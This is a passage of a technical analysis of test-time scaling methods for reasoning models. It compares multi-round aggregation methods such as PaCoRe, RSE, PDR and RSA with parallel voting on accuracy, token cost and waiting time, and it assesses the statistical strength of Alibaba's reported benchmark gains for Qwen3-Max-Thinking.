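*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) ranks separate summaries as the most expensive form of aggregation, because each summary needs its own request, which may fill a whole context window. It proposes an agent that looks at the final solutions, finds where they differ, and reads only the relevant parts of the trajectories. The agent can therefore miss an error in a part it doesn't read.

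### Tokens, money and waiting time

Sixteen attempts can run at the same time, but if they are split into four rounds of four, each round has to wait for the previous one. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) measures delay as the number of tokens in the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* that research on test-time scaling has often left out delay. Madaan and colleagues, however, report total and sequential budgets separately.

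The next table compares three ways to use sixteen attempts of 30,000 tokens. Notes again take 1,000 tokens per attempt. In the multi-round design they accumulate, so the input to each of the last four attempts includes notes from the twelve earlier ones. The times assume 62.8 tokens per second, the speed Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 Max Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives for the model's non-thinking version. They exclude the time needed to process input.

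| | 16 attempts, then a vote | 16 attempts, then notes and a synthesis | Four rounds of four, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 480,000 | 516,000 | 492,000 |
| Tokens read | few | 496,000 | 456,000 |
| Price | $2.88 | $3.69 | $3.50 |
| Tokens in sequence | 30,000 | 51,000 | 123,000 |
| Waiting time | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |

The multi-round design generates roughly the same number of tokens as the vote (2.5% more), but it costs 22% more, processes about twice as many tokens in total and takes four times as long.

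The later attempts would have to be shorter to offset this, and how much shorter depends on the measure. To match the vote in written tokens, the twelve later attempts would have to average 29,000 tokens, a cut of 3%. To match its cost, they would have to average about 22,400, a cut of a quarter, which is plausible because later answers in *Think Twice* were about a third shorter. Matching it in total tokens read and written would require an average of 6,600. No cut would match its waiting time, because the first round alone takes as long as the whole vote.

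Counting only output tokens would make Alibaba's claim of "roughly the same token consumption" fair if its baseline also reads its attempts and writes a synthesis of them, but not if the baseline takes a vote. Counting input and output tokens equally gives reading too much weight, because an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token. For a customer, the best single measure is money, and waiting time should be reported alongside it.

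A fair test would also let the baseline generate as many tokens as the new method. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) does this by measuring the accuracy of voting with every number of attempts from one to sixteen, then comparing each method with voting at the same number of generated tokens. The count includes every critique, reflection and check that the model writes, but no input tokens, which favours methods that reread their own work. Even so, none of the seven methods reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and they did reliably worse in ten. With a 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting an answer scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than voting with the same number of generated tokens.

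Those were small models without training in self-correction, but for a model with that training, working in sequence can be worth the delay. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write, check and repair programs. At 160,000 tokens per problem, repeated repair solved about 49% of 456 hard programming problems, compared with about 45% for independent attempts ranked by the model's own checks. Repair levelled off at about 55%, and running sixteen such chains in parallel raised the score to 61% at 7.6 million tokens.

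A sequential method can finish sooner than a parallel one if it writes fewer tokens and the parallel attempts share limited hardware, because the attempts then don't all run at once. In *CoRefine* (2026), a small controller uses the model's confidence to guide refinement, which took 2.7 iterations on average. On AIME 2024, the system took 10.38 hours and reached 90.0% accuracy, while a vote over twenty attempts took 11.85 hours and reached 90.6%. Alibaba claims equal token use rather than lower, so its method would not get this advantage.

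### Storing trajectories in temporary weights

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, from November 2026, takes the trajectories out of the context window. Its method, TTT-Consolidate, briefly trains the model on them and then has it answer from the question alone, so it is not test-time scaling in the strict sense. Training changes only an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights, and each question starts from the same initial adapter.

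For a question Q with trajectories R₁, …, R_N, the method adjusts the adapter φ by a few gradient steps to reduce

L(φ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log p_φ(Rₙ,ₜ | Q, Rₙ,<ₜ),

where Rₙ,ₜ is the t-th token of trajectory n and Rₙ,<ₜ the tokens before it. In other words, the model becomes better at predicting its input trajectories. On its own, that would teach it to repeat their mistakes. A longer training phase beforehand therefore chooses the initial adapter so that the model solves the problem after the update, using solutions from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Deep Think as targets. Without this phase, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2026 fell from 26.7% to 5.0% when every trajectory it received was wrong.

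In the main tests, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B received eight trajectories per question on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. When all eight were wrong, TTT-Consolidate averaged 23.6% with the smaller model and 40.8% with the larger, while the best methods that read the trajectories in context reached 13.0% and 19.6%. When up to three of the eight could be right, TTT-Consolidate scored 35.4% with the smaller model, against 25.8% for the best in-context method. In this second setting, however, simply prompting Qwen3-4B to think over the trajectories scored 61.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 47.6% for TTT-Consolidate.

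Another experiment exposed a weakness of in-context reading. The researchers took sets of trajectories that were mostly correct and swapped the correct and incorrect final answers, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Accuracy fell by up to 52 points for a prompted model and up to 64 for a model trained by reinforcement learning to aggregate trajectories, but by only 5 to 17 points for TTT-Consolidate. The in-context models evidently relied heavily on counting answers. A multi-round system that passes on answers along with the reasoning could have the same problem.

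Combining the trajectories before the model answered also mattered. Training eight separate adapters, one per trajectory, and voting on their answers scored 10.3 points lower. This indirectly supports an extraction step that reads all the attempts together, even though it uses more tokens.

The results provide less evidence about whether wrong trajectories are worth keeping. When all eight trajectories were wrong, TTT-Consolidate scored about five points below the same model reasoning from scratch with up to 16,000 tokens. About half of those wrong trajectories came from a weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the model that received them could solve many of the questions itself.

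The method takes about 50% more computation than a vote over the same eight trajectories, but a vote with that much extra computation scored no higher. On one H100 GPU, the update took 1.9 seconds and the whole answer took 25.2 seconds, not counting the time to generate the trajectories. In-context aggregation with thinking took 55.0 seconds, mostly because its output limit was twice as high; with the same limit, it took 25.9 seconds. Training raised peak memory from about 16 GB to 22 GB, though the memory used for the context fell by 42%.

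These results don't cover trajectories long enough to strain Alibaba's context window, because the evaluation removed the long reasoning and kept only the written solutions. Those had a median length of 762 tokens, so all eight fitted into a prompt of about 6,200 tokens. This suggests a simpler alternative to experience extraction, which is to pass on the short solution that a reasoning model already writes at the end of each attempt. These solutions would take up about as much space in the next round as 1,000-token notes, and they would need no extraction step. However, they would leave out abandoned approaches and doubts, which extracted experience would have to include to justify the extra computation.

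## Experiments on published methods with a similar design

Alibaba published no ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a method to measure what it contributes. Other groups have run ablations on their own multi-round methods. Because those systems are different and mostly use much smaller models, the results show what this kind of design can do but don't establish what Qwen3-Max-Thinking's version does.

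### Passing on written solutions

PaCoRe (Parallel Coordinated Reasoning), a method from the Chinese AI company StepFun, passes conclusions from one round to the next without an extraction step (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, *PaCoRe*, 2026). In each round, the model reads the question and the messages from the previous round, then writes several trajectories in parallel. A compaction step deletes the reasoning and keeps only each trajectory's conclusion, the short solution written at its end, as a message for the next round. The last round has one trajectory, and its conclusion is the answer.

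The experiments used three settings. The low setting runs 4 parallel trajectories and then a final one, the medium setting runs 16 and then a final one, and the high setting runs 32, then 4, then a final one. Only the high setting has an intermediate round, so low and medium amount to a single synthesis, much as in *HEAVYSKILL*.

StepFun also trained the model for this task with reinforcement learning, starting from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B. For each training problem, the model received 16 to 24 earlier solutions, wrote its own, and earned a reward if its answer was correct. In mathematics, StepFun first kept only problems on which fewer than 9 of 24 earlier solutions were right, so that copying the most common answer would often fail.

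The next table compares PaCoRe with majority voting over the starting model's answers. The token counts are for HMMT 2025 and include only generated tokens.

| Method | Tokens per question | HMMT 2025 | AIME 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 4 | 0.19 million | 82.3 | 87.0 | 69.7 |
| Vote over 16 | 0.77 million | 85.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| Vote over 256 | 12.4 million | 84.7 | 90.0 | 73.0 |
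| PaCoRe, low | 0.24 million | 88.1 | 89.7 | 76.1 |
| PaCoRe, medium | 0.87 million | 92.9 | 92.5 | 77.3 |
| PaCoRe, high | 1.8 million | 94.5 | 93.7 | 78.4 |

On HMMT, PaCoRe scored higher with four attempts and a synthesis than a vote that used about fifty times as many tokens. But PaCoRe's model had 700 more iterations of training than the model that voted, so a fairer baseline would use votes from PaCoRe's own model. PaCoRe's training problems can also improve a model without parallel attempts. When Hu and colleagues used them for ordinary reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 66.0 to 74.0.

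A later StepFun model allows a cleaner comparison of results with and without multiple attempts, although the comparison lacks a voting baseline. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for text and images that had 500 iterations of PaCoRe training. The same trained model scored 87.7% on AIME 2025 with one attempt and 94.4% with 16 attempts and a synthesis. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, the gain was only 2 points.

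Hu and colleagues also ran an ablation that tests Alibaba's third premise. They turned compaction off and passed on whole trajectories instead of conclusions. Accuracy on HMMT 2025 fell as the system used more tokens, and the context window limited how far it could scale, whereas accuracy kept rising with compaction on. This is good evidence for short messages, although whole trajectories were probably unfamiliar input because the model had been trained on conclusions. The result also does not show that extraction justifies its extra computation, because PaCoRe's compaction only cuts text and needs no extra model call.

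### Passing on extracted findings

The closest published match to Alibaba's description is Recycling Search Experience (RSE), from the Beijing Institute of Technology and the social media company Xiaohongshu. Its motivation is almost the same as Alibaba's. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* that independent attempts keep deriving the same conclusions and hitting the same dead ends.

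After each round, the model reads its own trajectories one at a time and adds to a running record the conclusions that later attempts can build on and warnings about approaches that failed. A small text-comparison model discards entries that closely resemble ones already in the record. The main model reads the record in every attempt of the next round. RSE needs no special training and no answer key.

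The main experiments used an initial round and three further ones, with 32 attempts in each. The baselines included a vote over the same total of 128 attempts, and an untrained imitation of PaCoRe that passed on written solutions. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open and much smaller relative of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, scored as follows:

| Test | Single run | Vote over 128 | Written solutions | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
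| HMMT 2025 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 50.5 | 56.3 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| HLE, 100 mathematics questions | 24.0 | 33.4 | 40.7 | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.2 | 64.6 | 60.3 | 68.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.2 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 72.7 |

The RSE figure is the average accuracy of the 32 attempts in the last round, so a final vote might raise it. The HLE result probably overstates the method's benefit. Wang and colleagues selected those 100 questions so that the model's success rate on single attempts ranged from 0% to 50%, which leaves room for improvement and means the first round often includes some correct attempts that later rounds can build on. On GPQA Diamond, which mixes recall with reasoning, the gain over voting was only 2 points.

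These results favour extracted findings over written solutions, especially for programming, where written solutions did slightly worse than a single run. But RSE does not always beat voting. With Phi-4-reasoning on IMO-AnswerBench, RSE scored 42.3% and voting scored 46.0%.

The experiments are also relevant to Alibaba's claim that later rounds skip settled work. On HMMT 2025, an attempt used about 23,300 tokens without a record and between 9,800 and 11,200 with one. A judge model examined 150 attempts from HMMT 2024 and found that, on average, an attempt used the record about 1.5 times as a shortcut, 2.2 times to avoid a known error and 2.0 times to verify a step. So the model seems to skip some derivations.

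However, shorter attempts are weak evidence by themselves. When the prompt included written solutions, attempts shrank further, to about 3,000 tokens, and scored lower. The most prominent words in their reasoning were "reference", "verify" and "check". The model was mostly checking the earlier answers instead of solving the problem.

Some of RSE's advantage over single runs also comes from more attempts finishing within the 38,000-token limit, which cut off some attempts in the initial round but few in later ones. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated part of the analysis with finished attempts only, and RSE still gained on the hardest problems.

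The paper's token counts add up to about 2.1 million output tokens per HMMT 2025 question for RSE, including extraction, and 3.0 million for the vote. RSE also used about 2.4 million input tokens. If input costs a fifth as much as output, as it did for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, RSE would be about 14% cheaper, but it took three times as long (1,052 seconds against 347). Alibaba's claim of better scores at roughly equal token use is therefore plausible for this kind of method, provided that later attempts become this much shorter.

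Conclusions and warnings were about equally useful. After three further rounds on HMMT 2025, a record of conclusions alone gave 83.3%, warnings alone 81.6%, and both 83.9%. On HMMT 2024, warnings did slightly better than conclusions, with 73.9% against 73.2%. Zhuang and colleagues found a preference for warnings on AIME, but it does not appear to be general.

### Why saving partial results could help

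Wang and colleagues give a simple model of why a record might beat independent attempts. Suppose that a solution requires L intermediate conclusions, and that each attempt finds conclusion j with probability pⱼ, independently of the others. Without a record, at least one of N attempts must find all of them, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p₁p₂⋯p_L)^N.

If the system saves every correct conclusion, each one only has to turn up once in N attempts, so the probability is

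[1 − (1 − p₁)^N] × [1 − (1 − p₂)^N] × ⋯ × [1 − (1 − p_L)^N].

If a problem requires five conclusions and each attempt has a 50% chance of finding each one, the probability of solving it within eight attempts is 22% without a record of earlier conclusions and 98% with one. The difference grows quickly with the number of conclusions, so long derivations should benefit most.

Two of the model's assumptions favor the record. The first is that an attempt can reach each conclusion without the others. In a real proof, one conclusion often depends on another, so an attempt that misses the first cannot reach the second. The second assumption is that only correct conclusions enter the record. Wang and colleagues relax it by subtracting ε, the probability that at least one harmful false entry gets in, from the guaranteed success rate. If each of eight updates has a 5% chance of adding such an entry,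 ε is 34%, and the guaranteed rate falls from 98% to 64%. This is a worst case, because it assumes that any harmful entry leads to failure.

### Summaries and equal budgets

Parallel-Distill-Refine (PDR) is the method in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (October 2025) that writes a new summary every round. In round r, the model writes M_r drafts in parallel, then condenses them into a text of at most κ tokens. In the next round, the model receives only that text, so the input to each attempt stays short regardless of the number of rounds.

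Madaan and colleagues measure token use with two budgets. The total budget adds up the input and output tokens of every call. The sequential budget, which estimates waiting time, counts only the tokens of calls on the path to the final answer. Drafts that run in parallel add to the total but not to the sequential budget.

With the same sequential budget of 49,000 tokens, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% on AIME 2024 with one long trajectory, 81.5% when it repeatedly revised a single solution, and 86.7% with PDR. On AIME 2025, the scores were 73.5%, 77.1% and 82.9%. These are substantial gains for the same waiting time, but PDR used many more tokens in total.

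PDR's accuracy advantage over a chain of single revisions can disappear when both methods use the same total number of tokens. With 442,000 tokens on AIME 2024, PDR reached 90.6%, and a chain of 17 revisions reached 90.4%. PDR needed only 172,000 tokens in sequence, so it gave about the same accuracy in well under half the waiting time. Across all the settings that Madaan and colleagues tried, the chain was more token-efficient with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while PDR was more token-efficient with o3-mini. They did not compare either method with voting, so the experiments cannot show whether PDR beats parallel sampling.

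They did compare a written summary with passing on solutions, after removing the reasoning. Each run had rounds of 16, 8 and 4 drafts:

| What the next round reads | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME 2025 | o3-mini, AIME 2024 | o3-mini, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of all solutions | 88.8 | 87.7 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| The two best, chosen separately for each attempt | 90.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 77.9 |
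| The same two best for every attempt | 87.7 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 75.4 |
| Two at random | 88.1 | 79.6 | 82.3 | 72.1 |

With the largest thinking budget, the summary beat two random solutions on AIME 2025 by 8 points with Gemini and 11 with o3-mini. On AIME 2024, its lead was at most about 3 points. With the smallest budget, Gemini's summary was no better than random selection on AIME 2025 (66.9% against 66.7%). A summary also has an inherent advantage because it draws on all the drafts, while the alternatives show only two. The experiment supports summaries in general, but does not show how much of the gain comes from good condensing and how much from access to more attempts.

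### The cost of wrong findings

RSE's records contain many errors. Gemini 3 Pro checked the entries for HMMT 2024 and judged 84% of the conclusions and 78% of the warnings to be valid, so nearly a fifth of the record was wrong. To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues kept the size of the record constant and replaced valid entries with invalid ones. They then ran one round of new attempts:

| Record for HMMT 2024 | Accuracy |
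|---|---|
| No record | 57.4 |
| No invalid entries | 73.8 |
| The record as extracted | 71.9 |
| 20% invalid | 70.1 |
| 40% invalid | 63.5 |
| 60% invalid | 59.5 |

Removing the errors from the extracted record would have gained about 2 points. Even a mostly false record was better than none, so the model evidently ignores or corrects many bad entries. But a record with 40% false entries did worse than a vote over 128 attempts, which scored 68.9% on the same test. As a rough guide to the danger of false "settled" claims, extraction can be wrong about one time in five and still beat voting, but not two times in five, at least for this model and test.

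In an extreme test, Madaan and colleagues passed only wrong solutions to the next round. Accuracy dropped sharply for both models, and more for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they passed only correct solutions, accuracy was higher than with random selection. They conclude that o3-mini is worse at checking the solutions it is given.

A further experiment gave Gemini one more round and twice as many first-round drafts on the four AIME 2024 questions it usually missed. On two of these questions, 3 of the 32 first drafts were correct. The success rate rose from 7 in 16 to 10 in 16 on one but stayed at 3 in 16 on the other, so the summary and revision do not always preserve a correct answer from the drafts. On the remaining two questions, no first draft was correct, and the success rate fell from 1 in 16 to zero on one and stayed at zero on the other. Four questions are too few for a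 general rule, but these results do not suggest that more rounds help when every first draft is wrong.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) compares reading earlier solutions with solving the problem afresh. When every earlier solution was wrong, reading them lowered accuracy on problems that the model could otherwise solve. Solutions to unrelated problems caused much of the same loss, so part of the harm comes from the additional text rather than the false claims in it. This fits the finding by Rodionov and colleagues that passages of Shakespeare shorten a model's reasoning. A short record should reduce this part of the harm, even if it is inaccurate.

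### Width or rounds

Alibaba limits the number of parallel trajectories and uses the saved compute for more rounds. Hu and colleagues seem to have found that the opposite works better. With the same total number of trajectories, one round of many parallel attempts followed by a synthesis scored higher on HMMT 2025 than a series of rounds with one attempt each.

Such a chain is an extreme case, however, in which each attempt reads one earlier conclusion and has nothing to compare it with, as in *Think Twice*. Alibaba says only that it limits the number of trajectories, which need not mean using just one. Many schedules lie between the two extremes, and Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA) helps explain how they behave.

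*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a pool of N solutions. To write each solution for the next pool, the model reads K solutions drawn at random from the current pool and tries to improve on them. After T steps, the system returns a random solution from the last pool. It doesn't score solutions or write a summary.

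"Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models" tested RSA on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a population of 16 solutions (N = 16), running for 10 steps (T = 10) and generating each new solution from 4 earlier ones (K = 4). This took 160 generations per problem. Voting used the same number, but the chain of revisions used only 10.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | SuperGPQA |
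|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 43.9 | 27.2 | 41.9 |
| Ten revisions of one solution | 53.3 | 39.2 | 43.5 |
| Vote over 160 | 68.3 | 35.0 | 48.2 |
| One aggregation step | 56.5 | 36.2 | 45.9 |
| RSA | 73.2 | 47.6 | 47.4 |

RSA beat the vote by 4.9 points on AIME and 12.6 on HMMT. The vote was slightly better on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on recall. Even with the same number of generations, RSA uses more compute, because each of its later generations also takes four solutions as input.

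Recursion also improved the results of a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. It raised the model's score from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles whose rules the solver must infer from a few examples.

On the mathematics tests, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the pool (pass@N) stayed roughly constant from step to step, while average accuracy rose towards it. Width therefore sets the upper limit on average accuracy, and additional rounds bring the average closer to that limit. Increasing the number of solutions read (K) from one to two gave the largest improvement, and raising it above three helped little on most tasks.

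This suggests a schedule with many attempts in the first round and fewer in later ones. Suppose each attempt at a hard question succeeds with probability 0.05, and the system is limited to 37 attempts. With three rounds of 12 and a final attempt, the first round has a 46% chance of producing at least one correct solution. With a first round of 32, followed by 4 and then 1, that chance rises to 81%. The later rounds need few attempts because they mainly serve to recognise and complete what the first round found.

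PaCoRe's best setting uses this structure. It scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than the medium setting on the three mathematics tests above, using about twice as many tokens. The best setting has both a wider first round and an extra round, so it is unclear which of them helped. Changing the number of trajectories in the second round made little difference. Accuracy on HMMT 2025 was 94.0% with 2 trajectories, 94.6% with 4 and 94.0% with 8.

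Alibaba's choice and PaCoRe's result are therefore compatible if Alibaba limits the number of trajectories mainly after the first round, or keeps the limit fairly high throughout. A small number in every round would be riskier. With RSE, accuracy on HMMT 2025 rose from 81.7% with 16 attempts per round to 83.9% with 32 and 85.5% with 64. These comparisons do not hold the total number of attempts constant, so they show that more attempts per round help, but not how best to divide a fixed total across rounds.

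### Limits of wide pools and many rounds

A larger pool of solutions does not help if the next round cannot pick out the good ones. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) ran RSA with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose over ten rounds, but enlarging the pool from 8 to 128 solutions lowered the final result by 6 points while using about 16 times the compute. Part of the cause was a rare kind of faulty response, containing tool calls, that spread through the pool from round to round. Scoring the solutions and removing the weak ones fixed this. On one problem, it raised accuracy from 40% to 87%, and larger pools then helped.

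A shared record carries the same risk, and RSE's filter removes repeated entries but does not check whether the remaining ones are true.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* gave each method 60 attempts per problem and counted the problems each one solved at any stage. With GPT-OSS-120B alone, the multi-round methods did not consistently solve more problems than 60 independent attempts did. One of them, Reasoning Cache, alternates between a single attempt and a summary, so it resembles the reconstruction of Alibaba's method with one trajectory per round.

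The reason was that runs settled on a narrow set of answers. Within four states, 61% to 89% of RSA runs had done so, depending on the model and test, as had 23% to 73% of Reasoning Cache runs. The comparison puts RSA at a disadvantage because four of its states contained 48 attempts, while four Reasoning Cache states contained only four. Settling is also desirable when the answer is right. The researchers estimate that at least 7.7% of these narrow sets contained only wrong answers even though another run on the same question had reached a correct one. Escaping these wrong sets would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points.

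Together with RSA's nearly constant pass@N, this suggests that multi-round methods help mostly by making a correct attempt more likely to become the final answer, and less by solving problems that parallel sampling would miss. This is still useful to users, who receive only one answer, but it is a more modest benefit than the one Alibaba describes, in which the model uses later rounds to focus on what earlier rounds left unresolved.

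Switching models between attempts helped the runs keep exploring. A random mixture of GPT-OSS-120B and two weaker models solved 3.3 points more of the problems than parallel sampling did. The weaker models also abandoned correct answers more often, so the final answer improved only when the system gradually shifted towards the strongest model. With that adjustment, RSA was 2.2 points more accurate on IMO-AnswerBench than with GPT-OSS-120B alone. Alibaba does not mention a second model in its description.

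When full solutions are too long to carry forward, a method has to select what to keep. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant of RSA that keeps only the last 4,000 tokens of each attempt. With four attempts of up to 40,000 tokens per prompt, this cuts the input from as much as 160,000 tokens to 16,000. Using tokens for longer reasoning improved accuracy more than using them to carry forward a longer ending. The report leaves a fully matched comparison with ordinary RSA for future work, so it is unknown how much the omitted text would have helped.

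### Learning to use earlier attempts

Models do not automatically make good use of other attempts. Before PaCoRe's training, the starting model gained almost nothing on LiveCodeBench from reading earlier solutions, however many it received. It ignored them and solved the problem from scratch, which Hu and colleagues call "reasoning solipsism". Its code solutions hardly ever referred to the earlier ones. On problems with short answers, it could at least choose the most common answer.

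Training steadily increased how often the model referred to the other attempts and how often it solved problems on which every message was wrong. On LiveCodeBench, PaCoRe's high setting reached 78.2%, compared with 70.6% for a single run of the starting model.

The untrained imitation of PaCoRe in the RSE experiments showed the same split between math and coding. Giving Qwen3-30B written solutions raised its accuracy well above a vote on HMMT but lowered it slightly on LiveCodeBench. RSE, also without training, gained 7 points over a single run on LiveCodeBench. This may be because a list of findings is easier to use than a set of complete programs, which differ in many irrelevant ways. A designer can apparently either train the model to read solutions or give it something easier to read.

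Ordinary reinforcement learning can worsen a model's results with RSA. After Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve problems directly, it did worse with RSA than the original model on four of five tests. When they added training problems that came with four earlier solutions, RSA results improved on every test except AIME 2025. Results on LiveCodeBench improved although the training included no programming problems.

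Madaan and colleagues separated the two effects more clearly with an 8-billion-parameter model. They took a version already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further with PDR steps included. On AIME 2024, this raised single-run accuracy by 2.5 points and PDR accuracy by 5.0. On AIME 2025, the gains were 1.7 and 4.6. So the model improved somewhat at mathematics in general, and more at working from a summary.

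Such training would probably help Qwen3-Max-Thinking too, but a strong model may not need it. DeepSeek-V3.2 had no special training for RSE, yet after two further rounds it scored 62.8% on the selected HLE questions, compared with 58.6% for a vote and 57.9% for written solutions.

### Gains over parallel sampling

The gains below were measured with different models, tests and definitions of an equal budget, so they can't be used to rank the methods. PaCoRe's figures compare its medium setting with a vote over 16 attempts, which used slightly fewer tokens, and they include the effect of extra training. The RSE and RSA comparisons match the number of attempts. Both methods sometimes score lower than a vote, so the best method probably depends on the task, as *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) also predicts.

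| Method | What it carries forward | Special training | Gain over parallel sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaCoRe | The written solution from each attempt | Yes | 4.0 to 7.0 points on three mathematics tests |
| RSE | An accumulating list of conclusions and warnings | No | −3.7 to +18.5 points, depending on model and test |
| PDR | A new summary each round, or selected solutions | Optional | Not measured |
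| RSA | Random groups of earlier solutions | Optional | −0.8 to +12.6 points, depending on the test |
| Reasoning Cache | A summary of a single line of attempts | None in this test | No consistent gain in problems solved at least once |

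## Alibaba's reported gains and independent tests

Alibaba's fourth premise is that experience extraction scores higher than parallel sampling at about the same token use. The evidence is five pairs of scores, which Alibaba Cloud gives without error margins. The table puts them next to the model's ordinary scores:

| Test | Single run | Parallel sampling | Experience method | Gain from parallel sampling | Further gain from experience |
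|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| HLE | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| HLE with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The experience method adds 2.0 to 3.4 points to the parallel baseline. On every test except LiveCodeBench, parallel sampling accounts for more than half of the gain over a single run, from 54% on GPQA to 74% on IMO-AnswerBench. Parallel sampling adds 4.1 points on average, and the experience method adds another 2.6. So most of heavy mode's benefit seems to come from parallel sampling, which was already a standard technique.

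The size of the further gain is believable. The closest published method, RSE, used a much smaller Qwen model and beat voting by 2.0 points on GPQA Diamond and by 4.0 points on both LiveCodeBench and IMO-AnswerBench.

The differences between tests fit Alibaba's explanation less well. If the method helped mainly by saving intermediate conclusions, scores should have risen most on long mathematical derivations, but they rose least on IMO-AnswerBench. This may be partly because the baseline left only 10.5% of those problems unsolved. The larger gain on LiveCodeBench makes sense if the model could check its programs between rounds, though Alibaba does not say whether the model ran them.

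The gains from parallel sampling are less certain than the further gains, because the single-run scores come from a separate table and Alibaba does not say whether the heavy-mode runs used the same token limits as the single runs. Token limits can matter a lot on hard problems. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B on competition problems at its highest effort setting, and 16% of its attempts reached the limit of 81,920 tokens. If Alibaba allowed longer attempts in heavy mode, some of the apparent gain from parallel sampling would come from the higher limit.

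### From percentage points to questions

The number of questions each gain represents depends on the size of the test. Alibaba's "GPQA" is almost certainly the 198-question Diamond set, because the company's table gives 92.4 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 91.9 for Gemini 3 Pro, which match the GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

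HLE has 2,500 questions, 2,158 of them text-only. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects scores that developers report. It lists Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which cannot read images, under the text-only set.

IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems. The number used in a LiveCodeBench test is harder to determine, because developers often test models only on recent problems. The benchmark's sixth version contains 1,055 problems, of which 175 were new.

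| Test | Questions | Additional correct answers | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5 | 26% |
| HLE, text only | 2,158 | 52 | 4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 1,055 or 175 | 36 or 6 | 28% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 8 | 19% |
| HLE with tools, text only | 2,158 | 54 | 6% |

The last two columns can give opposite impressions. On GPQA, the method removes a quarter of the baseline's errors, but that is five questions. On HLE, it solves ten times as many additional questions but leaves 96% of the errors. One would expect so many errors to remain if many HLE questions depend on facts the model doesn't know.

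### How much of the gain could be chance?

A benchmark score is uncertain because the model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, and because it might score higher or lower on a different set of equally hard questions. Repeating the benchmark reduces only the first source of uncertainty.

Alibaba seems to have averaged its GPQA scores over several runs. A single run on the 198 questions can't produce 90.3% or 92.8%, since 179 correct answers make 90.4% and 184 make 92.9%. Four runs for each score would fit, with 715 and 735 correct answers out of 792. Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but the scores still depend on which 198 questions were chosen. For a system that scores about 90%, a single run has a standard error of about 2 points, nearly as large as the reported gain.

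A paired test can do better because both systems answered the same questions. Let b be the number of questions that only the experience method gets right, and c the number that only the baseline gets right. The other questions do not help to choose between the methods. If the two were equally good, each of the b + c questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as the observed one would have probability

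2 × P(X ≤ c),

where X is the number of heads in b + c tosses (for b greater than c). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if this probability is below 5%.

Alibaba has not published b and c, only scores that imply the difference between them. That is enough to work out when the gains would be significant in a single run of each system:

| Test | b − c | When the gain would be significant |
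|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5 | Never (6% at best) |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 8 | If only the baseline solves at most 2 problems |
| LiveCodeBench, 175 problems | 6 | If the baseline solves no problem that the method misses |
| LiveCodeBench, 1,055 problems | 36 | Always |
| HLE | 52 | If the systems differ on fewer than about 700 questions |
| HLE with tools | 54 | If the systems differ on fewer than about 760 questions |

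The GPQA result is therefore weak evidence by itself. Even if the method had corrected five wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 6% of the time. If it had corrected ten and made five wrong, the probability would be 30%.

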